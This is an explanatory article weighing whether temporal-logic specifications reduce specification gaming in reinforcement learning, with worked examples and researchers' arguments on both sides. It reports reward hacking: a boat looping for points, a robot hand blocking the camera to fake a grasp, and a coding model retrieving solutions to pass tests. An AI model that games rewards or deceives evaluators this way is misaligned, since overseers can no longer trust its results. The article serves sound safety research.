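# Whether formal task specifications reduce specification gaming in practice

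## Reward functions, temporal logic and specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer normally writes the rule that produces the reward, and agents sometimes find ways to collect a high reward without doing the job the designer intended. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. One proposed remedy replaces the hand-written rule with a formula of temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must happen over time. Supporters expect a precise formula to leave fewer loopholes, while critics expect agents to exploit whatever the formula omits or gets wrong. Both positions depend on how agents learn and how a formula is turned into a training signal.

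### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the position of a robot and the contents of its gripper, and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a numerical reward r. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point.

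The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the episodes that π produces, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, so a policy that earns the reward sooner scores higher. Designers can set γ to 1 when every episode has a fixed maximum length, since the sum then stays finite.

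Q-learning, one of the simplest training methods, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action slightly towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the new state, discounted by γ. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, which lets it discover behaviour that nobody showed it. The designer's purpose can influence the policy only through r, unless the designer constrains the agent in some other way.

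### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, treats "reward hacking" as a synonym.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human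 players without needing to finish the race, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here. The problem was a misspecification, a difference between what the designer wants, written down or not, and the objective as written. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification in an intricate way that a poorer algorithm would miss. A reward function that has caused no trouble with a weak learner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

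Specification gaming requires both a high score and a failed task. An agent that never learns to steer the boat also fails the task, but anyone reading its low score can see that something is wrong.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

The points in CoastRunners are a hand-crafted reward, a numerical rule that someone writes and tunes directly. A formal specification states the task in a language with exact semantics, and temporal logic is the most important such language here.

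A temporal logic formula is built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at the door". A labelling function, which may be a few lines of code or a sensor with a trained classifier, decides which propositions are true in each state. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* with a simulated office, a grid of 12 by 9 squares, in which an agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. A walk of four moves becomes the sequence {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, where each set contains the propositions true in that state. Such a sequence is called a trace. Formulas are evaluated only on traces, so a specification cannot account for an event that no proposition records.

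Computer scientists first proposed linear temporal logic for specifying concurrent programs, and its standard traces are infinite. Episodes end, however, so many researchers in reinforcement learning use a version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analyse in detail. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), it has four main operators. At position i of a trace whose last position is H:

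- X φ ("next") holds if there is a position i + 1 and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at i or at some later position up to H.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at every position from i to H.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some position j, at i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "¬F¬φ".

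On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, because there is no next moment. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof language Lean, therefore also includes a "weak next" that is true there. The meaning of G F φ changes more. On an infinite trace it means that φ keeps recurring forever, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it is equivalent to φ holding at the last position. A designer who writes G F at_base to keep a patrol robot coming back to its base has required only that the robot be there when the episode stops.

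### Robustness

Satisfaction as defined so far is all or nothing. Robustness is a number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, define it for a logic whose basic statements are inequalities of the form f(s) < c. The robustness of such a statement is the margin c − f(s), and fixed rules extend it to compound formulas. Negation flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "a implies b" takes the larger of b's robustness and the negative of a's. G takes the minimum over the remaining positions, and F the maximum.

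Suppose a quantity s takes the value 11 and then 5, and the basic statement is s < 10. The margins are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5. F(s < 10) has robustness max(−1, 5) = 5, so the trajectory satisfies it by a margin of 5. G(s < 10) has robustness min(−1, 5) = −1, so the trajectory violates it by a margin of 1. X(s < 10), evaluated at the first position, has robustness 5. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

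Calculating robustness requires a numerical measure of each condition. "Collision" converts easily into a distance to the nearest obstacle, but "the floor is clean" has no obvious numerical measure, so someone has to choose one.

### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that must pick up a parcel and deliver it, avoid collisions, and clean up any spill. As a formula:

F(pickup ∧ F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean)

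The outer "and" signs join the formula's clauses. The first holds if the robot picks up the parcel at some point and delivers it then or later. The second holds if no collision ever occurs. The third holds if, whenever there is a spill, a cleaning happens at that moment or later. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies a formula of almost the same shape in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and perform a reset if it ever steps on a certain square.

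The trace {}, {pickup}, {spill}, {clean}, {deliver} satisfies the robot's formula. If a second spill occurs at the last step without cleaning, the whole formula fails, even if the delivery succeeds. If no spill occurs, the third clause holds without any cleaning, which is called vacuous satisfaction. The formula doesn't mention scratched walls or blocked corridors, so it neither requires nor forbids these side effects.

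The robot's present position is not enough information to train on this formula, because arriving at the door with "deliver" true deserves a reward only if "pickup" was true earlier. Parac and colleagues handle such tasks with a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks how far the task has progressed and adds its current state to what the agent observes. Bacchiani gets the same effect by rewriting the formula after every step so that it contains only the requirements still open. Once the delivery robot has the parcel, for example, the first clause shrinks to F deliver. A spill adds F clean, and a later cleaning removes it. A collision turns the entire formula into "false", and nothing the robot does afterwards can repair it. If the episode ends with only the two G clauses left, the trace has satisfied the formula.

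### How a formula enters training

Bacchiani distinguishes four uses of a formula in reinforcement learning, which differ a good deal in how much influence they give it.

- The formula can serve as an evaluation only. The robot trains on some other reward, and the designer afterwards measures how often its runs satisfy the formula. This can expose a bad policy but does nothing to improve it.
- It can supply a sparse acceptance reward, say 1 at the end of an episode that satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is then exactly the probability of satisfying the formula. The drawback is that a robot which delivers the parcel and forgets the spill gets the same 0 as a robot that never moves.
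- It can supply a graded reward that also separates better failures from worse ones. Li and colleagues use robustness, calculated once over the whole trajectory. Other methods reward progress towards satisfaction, measured for example by how far a reward machine is from its accepting state.
- It can run as a monitor beside the learner and leave the reward alone. Some monitors pass their own state to the policy as extra information, and others block actions, for instance a motor command that would drive the robot into a wall. Blocking suits G ¬collision. It is much less use for the delivery clause, because ruling out individual actions does not by itself get a parcel to the door.

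The sparse and graded versions are both logical rewards, that is, rewards computed from a formula.

### From intended task to learned policy

Training on a logical reward involves a chain of five items:

intended task → formula → propositions → reward → learned policy

An error can enter at each link, and the symptoms differ.

The formula may fail to express the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hand-crafted reward with the same problem. An agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to be aligned with the blue one, but a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. The delivery formula has a similar gap. If the robot spills something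 in the kitchen and again in the hall, then cleans only the hall, the third clause still holds because "spill" and "clean" don't specify a location.

Even when a formula is perfect, its propositions can be assigned the wrong truth values. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines from experience assume a faultless labelling function, while real sensors and classifiers make mistakes. Random mistakes are a milder problem than mistakes the agent can learn to cause. Krakovna and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues both describe a simulated robot hand whose human evaluators watched through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were in effect the labelling function for "grasped". Similarly, a delivery robot whose "clean"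 label comes from its own camera could satisfy the spill clause by pointing the camera away from the puddle.

Converting a formula into a reward function carries its own risks. Designers often add intermediate bonuses to speed up learning, and this practice, called shaping, can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding the change in some measure of progress from each step to the next, so that the intermediate terms cancel over an episode. For one such scheme, Bacchiani proves that the expected total reward equals c + k·P, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula, c is a constant and k is a positive constant. The best policies are therefore the same as under the sparse reward. Without such a guarantee, an agent can get a high reward while violating the formula. Checking finished runs against the formula will reveal these violations, but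 it will not reveal that a clause is missing from the formula or that the labels are false.

Finally, the learner may not find a good policy even when one exists. Bacchiani reports benchmarks in which some ways of using the formula failed to produce a policy that satisfied it, or needed far more training episodes to do so. These ordinary failures show up as low scores. The problem is less visible when several quite different policies all earn the full reward. For example, a robot that cleans up every spill and a robot that has learned a route where spills never happen can earn the same reward, which is the only measure available in training. Which one the designer gets then depends on the details of the learning algorithm.

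## The case that logic makes objectives precise and checkable

Advocates of logical specifications object that an agent can earn more of a hand-crafted reward without doing more of the task. Li and colleagues argue that ad hoc rewards fail to capture what complex tasks mean, which makes it hard to prove that a higher reward means the requirements are better satisfied. They cite an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it clears up, and so may learn to make a mess first. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trace the problem to the usual form of such rewards, a weighted sum of measurements, which they consider ambiguous because its meaning depends on the weights.

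The proposed remedy combines four claims:

- A formula has one exact meaning, so every trace either satisfies it or does not.
- Software can translate the formula into a reward, so nobody has to tune one by hand.
- Clauses compose, so a designer can write requirements one at a time and join them.
- People and programs can inspect the formula before any training takes place.

In the conference tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2023) list three faults of specifying tasks with rewards: tasks are hard to express, rewards are not compositional, and agents can hack them. They present temporal logic as a way to mitigate these faults. Others go further and say that logic prevents any mismatch between the stated objective and the intended one.

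### The pickup loop

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot pays 1 for every pickup, to encourage early progress, and 5 for a delivery, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit. A robot that picks up the parcel, drops it and picks it up again every two steps collects, counting from the first pickup:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

A robot that delivers the parcel eight steps after its first pickup collects:

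1 + 5 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 5.6

The loop is worth about nine times as much as the delivery. A time limit helps only if it is tight, because six pickups, the last ten steps after the first, are already worth 5.7. Raising the delivery reward also works, but the reward must exceed about 53, or about 74 in a larger building where the delivery takes forty steps.

If the robot instead trains on the formula, with a sparse acceptance reward of 1, it receives nothing for the pickup loop, because the loop never includes a delivery and so fails the clause F(pickup ∧ F deliver). A robot that delivers the parcel and meets the other two clauses receives the reward once, however many times it picked the parcel up. Similarly, under G(spill → F clean), a robot that spills and then cleans does no better than one that never spills.

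The formula also stops the agent from trading one reward term against another. Suppose the hand-crafted reward includes a penalty of 0.2 for a collision, and a shortcut that scrapes a wall gets the parcel delivered after eight steps instead of fourteen. The earlier delivery raises the discounted delivery reward from 4.34 to 4.61. This gain of 0.27 exceeds the penalty, so scraping the wall increases the total reward. Under the formula, the agent loses the whole reward after a single collision. Some designers will find that too strict, because a light scrape is treated the same as never delivering, and a robot that has already scraped the wall gains nothing by finishing the job.

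A careful hand-crafted reward could remove the loop too. The designer could reward only the first pickup, or subtract 1 for each drop. In the second case, every cycle gains 1 and then loses 0.99, so looping forever is worth only about 0.5. But the advocates argue that the designer has to foresee each such problem. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) lists repeated rewards for a completed sub-goal among the problems with writing sub-goal rewards by hand. It also lists deciding how much a sub-goal should count against a violated constraint, and handling sub-goals that the agent can achieve in several ways.

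It can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the logic. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh discuss the cart-pole problem, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is 1 per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2 units of the centre. An agent can earn the full reward while the cart drifts slowly sideways, as long as the episode ends before the cart leaves that range. Their formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units. It also requires that, at every moment, the cart's speed is below 0.01 then or at some later time. They concede that one could tighten the hand-written reward instead, but argue that the agent would then find too few rewarded states and take longer to train. The comparison therefore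 changes both the notation and the limits, and the narrower limit on position would restrict the drift in either notation.

### One meaning in every environment

The delivery reward above had to rise from 53 to 74 only because the building grew. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) base their case for logical specifications on this kind of dependence. They compare a reward function to a program and the environment to its input, and want one program that works on every input. Rewards suit tasks whose outcomes can all be measured in the same unit, such as money or energy, but Littman and colleagues doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

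In their worked example, an agent must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, and it can take one of two routes. The bumpy route passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. On the slippery route, the agent gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal without entering one. Since the bumpy route never succeeds at the task as stated, the slippery route is the right choice for any p below 1.

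Let the goal pay 1, each step in a bad state cost r, and the discount factor be 0.8. Being stuck forever then counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 visits to a bad state, so the slippery route has 5p expected visits against 1 for the bumpy route. It earns the higher return only when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

Any penalty r above 0.16 produces the right choice when p = 0.1. No penalty works when p = 0.3, because the slippery route then has 1.5 expected visits and raising r lowers its score further. Only negative values of r would work, and those reward the agent for hitting things. The formula ¬bad U goal, which has no number to adjust, ranks the slippery route higher in both cases.

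This limit applies to rewards that depend only on the current state, but not to every hand-crafted reward. Littman and colleagues explain that their method succeeds because it adds a bit of memory recording whether a bad state has already occurred. A hand-crafted reward with the same bit, given for reaching the goal only if no bad state has occurred, also gets the right answer for every p. Translating a formula adds that memory automatically, but a designer working by hand has to realise that the task needs it.

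Exactness can also make an objective harder to learn. Over an endless run, an action that keeps the agent in a good state with probability 1 satisfies "always good", while one that slips once in a million steps on average will eventually violate it. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell such actions apart in every environment. Littman and colleagues conclude that standard temporal logic is too strict for learning, and they replace its operators with versions that expire after a random number of steps. "Always" then means "until a random deadline". An agent can learn this version, but it is not quite what the designer wrote.

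### Automatic translation into reward

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) state the advocates' position most boldly. They write in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* that specifying properties in linear temporal logic "inherently prevents mismatches" between the intended behaviour and the behaviour an agent learns by maximising reward.

The theorem they rely on concerns infinite runs. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace, and the run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton can keep returning to certain accepting states forever. At each visit to an accepting state the agent receives 1 − β, and the discount factor for that step is β. Elsewhere the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ. Leaving aside the discounting between visits, a run that returns forever collects

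(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1

A run that stops returning to accepting states receives the reward 1 − β only finitely many times, so its total reward approaches 0 as β approaches 1. If γ approaches 1 faster than β does, the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) extends the approach to a logic with real-valued measurements and real-time deadlines. Its reward machine also records how long each obligation has been open. Any policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

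These results are strong for the step from formula to reward. A designer using such a translation doesn't need to worry that the agent will find a pickup loop in the reward code, although some other translations in use lack this guarantee. However, the phrase "intended behaviour" overstates the theorem, which relates the reward to the formula, not to the designer's intention. If the designer writes F pickup and forgets the delivery, the theorem guarantees only that an optimal robot will be good at picking up parcels, and the robot may never deliver them.

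### Composition of clauses

Li, Ma and Belta give the example of a robot learning to use an oven. It has to set the temperature and timer, preheat, open the door, put the item in and close the door, in that order, and it must not open the door until preheating has finished. If the objective is a weighted sum, adding a term for each step changes the balance among all the existing terms. If it is a logical formula, the designer can add a clause without changing what the earlier clauses mean.

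Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani turn this into a small language called SPECTRL. Its four constructions tell the agent to achieve a condition, to do a task while ensuring that a condition always holds, to do one task and then another, or to do either of two tasks. A drone that must photograph something at q and return to its owner at p gets the specification

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

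where O is a building. A compiler converts this into a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but also stores four numbers: how close the drone came to q, how close it came to p, its smallest distance from the building and its lowest fuel level. The reward for a completed run, before the compiler adds partial credit to speed up learning, is the smallest of the four. Plenty of spare fuel therefore can't compensate for flying into the building, as it could in a weighted sum.

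Composition can help with learning as well as with writing specifications. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that simply converting a specification into a reward scales poorly to large specifications. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) instead splits the specification into a graph with one edge for each subtask. Its algorithm, DIRL, trains a separate policy for an edge when it needs one and gives the edge a weight of −log P, where P is the policy's probability of success. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. In one test, an agent must visit either of two corner rooms and then a third, but no path leads directly from one of the two to the third. The formula doesn't include this fact, so the algorithm learns it through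 the edge's weight. The number of training samples grows roughly linearly with the size of the specification, which is good evidence that composition makes long tasks easier to learn. It doesn't show whether composition also makes designers less likely to forget a clause.

### Inspection before training

Before training anything, a designer can write the pickup loop as a trace, {pickup}, {}, {pickup}, {}, and check that the formula rejects it. The designer can also calculate the loop's return under the hand-crafted reward, but 50.3 reveals a problem only when compared with the 5.6 for an actual delivery, so the designer has to think of both behaviours. A formula accepts or rejects each trace on its own, though someone still has to think of the right traces or have a program generate them.

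Inspection is worth less if important parts of the objective are out of sight. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, say that logic brings reward design closer to human language and makes it easier to interpret, but they also criticise the usual practice of treating the labelling function as a black box. It invites errors, they argue, and undermines the interpretability of the formulas. Consider a warehouse robot that must collect a particular box. Instead of leaving a proposition such as "at the right box" to the labelling function, Olivieri and colleagues put the condition into the formula itself:

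(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

Here (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the box's position, r is the permitted distance and i is the box's identifier. A general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic evaluates the condition without special code. A reader can see that 10 is the weight limit and question it. The position and weight still come from sensors and databases, which may be wrong. A visible condition also helps only if readers understand it, so the advocates' case depends heavily on how well people read formulas, which researchers have tested.

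### Guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend this hope from single robot tasks to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

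They also argue that a safety specification can include bounded reward functions but not unbounded ones, because it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A robot that has delivered the parcel and met every other clause has nothing more to gain, while a robot rewarded for each pickup can always gain more by making another. Bounding the reward removes the incentive to push a measure to extremes, though an agent may still completely satisfy a bad specification.

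Any such proof depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37 percent. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit.

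Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Engineers routinely write requirements such as collision avoidance for robots, and they suggest further manageable cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. A measurable substitute for harm may track people's judgements well in ordinary situations but stop tracking them once a system optimises against it, so the specification may have to be highly accurate. They answer that most other approaches also need some formal objective, and that AI systems could help by criticising proposed specifications or finding cases where two candidates conflict.

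*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. Where feasible, an AI agent would attach to each consequential action a short certificate that anyone can check, proving that the action satisfies a formal condition. The paper states that the certificate does not prove that the condition reflects the safety, legal or ethical requirements behind it, and assigns that problem to governance and risk management.

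## The case that logic moves the error elsewhere

Critics of logical specifications point to the gap between a formal condition and its purpose, which specialists in program verification have acknowledged for decades. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, recalls that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted to keep the question of whether a program satisfies its formal specification strictly separate from the question of whether anyone would want such a program. Mathematics can answer only the first question.

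Jackson thinks this separation works for a purely mathematical task but not for traffic lights. Engineers can write exact rules for switching the lamps at a simple crossroads. But they want orderly and safe traffic, which depends on drivers, pedestrians and the road layout. The control program interacts with these only through its lamps, crossing buttons and road sensors. Jackson writes that "a formalized requirement is always incomplete".

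### Two sets of behaviour

The argument is easiest to state with sets. Let I be the set of behaviours that the designer would accept, and S the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula. A proof, or a training run that ends in perfect satisfaction, shows that the agent's behaviour lies in S. The designer wants it to lie in I. The sets can differ in two ways:

- Some acceptable behaviours may lie outside S, in which case the formula is too strict.
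- Some behaviours in S may lie outside I. These are the holes in the formula, and gaming is possible whenever the agent can reach one.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, discuss both errors in synthesis, where software constructs a controller directly from a formula, without learning. They call a specification complete if everything that satisfies it matches the user's intent, so that S lies entirely inside I. They add that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on what the user had in mind. Holes are the harder error to notice. If a formula is so strict that no controller can meet it, the synthesis tool fails and may return a counterexample. If the formula is too loose, the tool returns a working controller without showing how it filled in what the formula left open.

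Their example is an arbiter, a controller that shares one resource between two processes. The signals r₁ and r₂ are requests, and g₁ and g₂ are grants:

G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

The formula requires that the two processes never get the resource together and that every request eventually leads to a grant. An arbiter can satisfy it by waiting for requests and answering them, but also by alternating between the grants g₁ and g₂ and ignoring the requests.

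Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing each → to ↔ so that grants depend on requests, but no arbiter can satisfy the resulting formula. Suppose process 1 is idle at one step and makes a request at the next. At the idle step r₁ is false, so F g₁ must be false too, which rules out every later grant to process 1. One step later, the formula requires such a grant. A synthesis tool would report the conflict, since the repaired formula is too strict, but the error is still revealing because two specialists made it while changing one symbol in a paper about writing specifications.

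If a loophole depends on something that no proposition represents, such as a scratched wall, the designer cannot close it just by rewriting the formula. The designer has to add a proposition for it first.

The harm a loophole does depends on how easily the agent finds it. For example, the delivery robot's spill clause accepts a run that cleans only one of two puddles. Suppose that early in training, after both spills have happened, a run cleans each puddle with independent probability 1/100. On average, 1 run in 10,000 cleans both puddles and 198 clean exactly one, so about 99.5 percent of the runs that satisfy the clause leave a puddle behind. If these runs also meet the other clauses, they all earn the same sparse acceptance reward, so training mostly reinforces cleaning only one puddle. Once the agent earns the full reward every time, it gets no additional reward for cleaning the other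 puddle.

### Indifference among satisfying behaviours

Under a sparse acceptance reward without discounting, every run that satisfies the specification gets the same top score, so every satisfying run the agent can reach has to be good. This requirement is stricter than the one for a hand-crafted reward, which can give fairly high scores to many bad behaviours without doing harm, as long as a good behaviour scores higher and the agent finds it.

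A reward of 1 for each puddle cleaned, for instance, would give 2 for cleaning both and 1 for cleaning one. It would also reward the robot for making puddles to clean, which is the fault that advocates of logic point out. But if the robot cannot spill anything, the crude reward supplies a preference that the formula lacks.

Discounting adds a preference to the acceptance reward as well, but only for speed. A robot that saves time by leaving fire doors open would receive a higher discounted reward.

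Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues made the indifference argument about synthesis in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009). They consider the formula G(r → g ∨ X g), which requires a grant at the same time as each request or one step later. One controller grants all the time, another grants exactly when it receives a request, and a third delays whenever it can. All three satisfy the formula, so it gives no grounds for choosing among them. The designer could add clauses against unnecessary grants, but Bloem and colleagues warn that such clauses are easy to forget, hard to get right and often impossible to satisfy together. There is also a limit to adding detail, since a designer who has to specify the exact behaviour in every situation might as well write the controller (*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, 2014).

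Bloem and colleagues propose keeping the formula and adding a graded score that ranks only the controllers that satisfy it. Any controller that violates the formula ranks below all of those, so a high score cannot compensate for a violation. This preserves the main thing advocates wanted from logic.

But the score can also be wrong. If it gives 1 point for every step without a grant, the delaying controller scores highest. Under constant requests it grants on every other step and averages 1/2, while the other two controllers grant on every step and average 0. If the score withholds the point only for unnecessary grants, the prompt and delaying controllers tie. The problem is worse with a looser formula, G(r → F g). Under it, a controller that grants once every k steps averages 1 − 1/k on the score that gives points for steps without a grant. Making clients wait longer always raises this average,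 so no controller with finite memory is best. The weak preferences in a graded objective therefore help only when they match what the designer wants, and an optimiser will exploit them when they don't.

### Critics in AI safety

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, applied the argument to AI in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The talk describes substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying AI systems against a world model and a safety specification. Hatfield-Dodds says of this plan that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather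 spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why, but supports formal verification as one method among several.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen Team, extends the argument to language models that write code, where the verifiers are tests and automated judges rather than temporal logic. Wang and colleagues argue that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, and that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. They add that training widens the gap because a model learns to exploit the places where the proxy and the intent differ.

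Wang and colleagues' evidence includes coding tasks in which the model must fix a fault in a repository and is rewarded if the code passes tests, which check only the final code. In training runs of one Qwen model, about 60 percent of attempts passed. Among the 4 percent of attempts in which the model retrieved a ready-made solution, 72 percent passed. Wang and colleagues responded by filtering out poorly specified tasks and monitoring the model's actions as well as its finished code. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by illegitimate means fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

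These results support the critics, since the tests had holes and the model exploited them. They also show that designers can close many holes once they know of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable, but that follows only if some hole always remains. If S lay inside I, even a stronger agent would find no holes, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can write such a specification for a task that matters.

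### The advocates' reply

Advocates answer that the alternatives are worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier: its acceptance of an answer tracks whether the answer is true, running it takes far fewer resources than producing a candidate answer, and a model trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, only formally grounded checkers, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, now meet all three, while human raters, learned reward models and language-model judges fail under enough optimisation pressure.

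The paper illustrates the cost of a poor judge with a simple selection problem. A system generates N candidates and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. If the verifier's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the expected quality of the chosen candidate is

ρ · E[best of N]

where E[best of N] is what a perfect verifier would achieve. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the imperfect verifier obtained 50.2 percent of the perfect verifier's gain. Learned reward models can do worse than this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that as a system optimised against a fixed reward model, its true quality rose and then fell while its measured reward kept rising.

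This is a good argument against replacing an existing formal checker with a neural network. It doesn't refute the set argument, though, because a proof checker that resists false proofs will still accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody needed.

Nora Ammann, who helped develop the Dalrymple proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety specification can be deliberately conservative. It can mark out which states the system may enter instead of describing everything people want. S then only has to lie inside I, not equal it, and the designer accepts losing some good behaviour. She also suggests verifying only that a simple backup controller could still recover from any state the AI system brings about, which is easier than verifying a complete notion of safety. She counts it as a further advantage that many different people can audit a formal specification.

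An exchange about DNA synthesis machines shows a benefit and a drawback of the conservative approach. Hatfield-Dodds objected to a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that such machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably refuse everything else. Engineers can state that property exactly, but the board must now answer the biological question, and the machine will refuse a harmless sequence that is missing from the list. Ammann accepts that some tasks don't allow even a conservative specification, and doubts that anyone can formally specify safety for a chatbot.

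### A smaller place for the error

The DNA list suggests a middle view, that the error moves to a place where people can look for it more easily. Another commenter on Ammann's post, who works on such guarantees, argues that they confine the error to two gaps, one between the world and its model and one between the world and the specification. Similarly, for an agent trained on a formula, the hope is that people would have to check only the formula and its propositions, provided that the formula is translated soundly into reward and training succeeds.

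A formula should also be easier to check than a hand-crafted reward, because whether it accepts a trace doesn't depend on the discount factor or the size of the building. This advantage applies only to what is written in the formula. A trained reader can go through the delivery formula's three clauses and five propositions in a few minutes. But if an image classifier with millions of parameters determines what counts as "clean", the error may be in the classifier, which is too large to check this way. The middle view is more convincing for tasks whose propositions are simple measurements than for tasks that depend on machine perception.

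### Four questions that divide the sides

Both sides can accept the set argument and still disagree about what designers should do. Their disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can address:

- **Does training preserve the formula's meaning?** Some translations into reward provably do, but many systems use graded rewards, discounting or approximations that may not.
- **How large are the holes in real formulas?** The set argument proves that holes are possible, not that they are common or serious. Examples invented to make a point can't settle this. Formulas and contracts that people wrote for actual use can, including those behind verified software and those used to train language models, where Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found models exploiting weak specifications.
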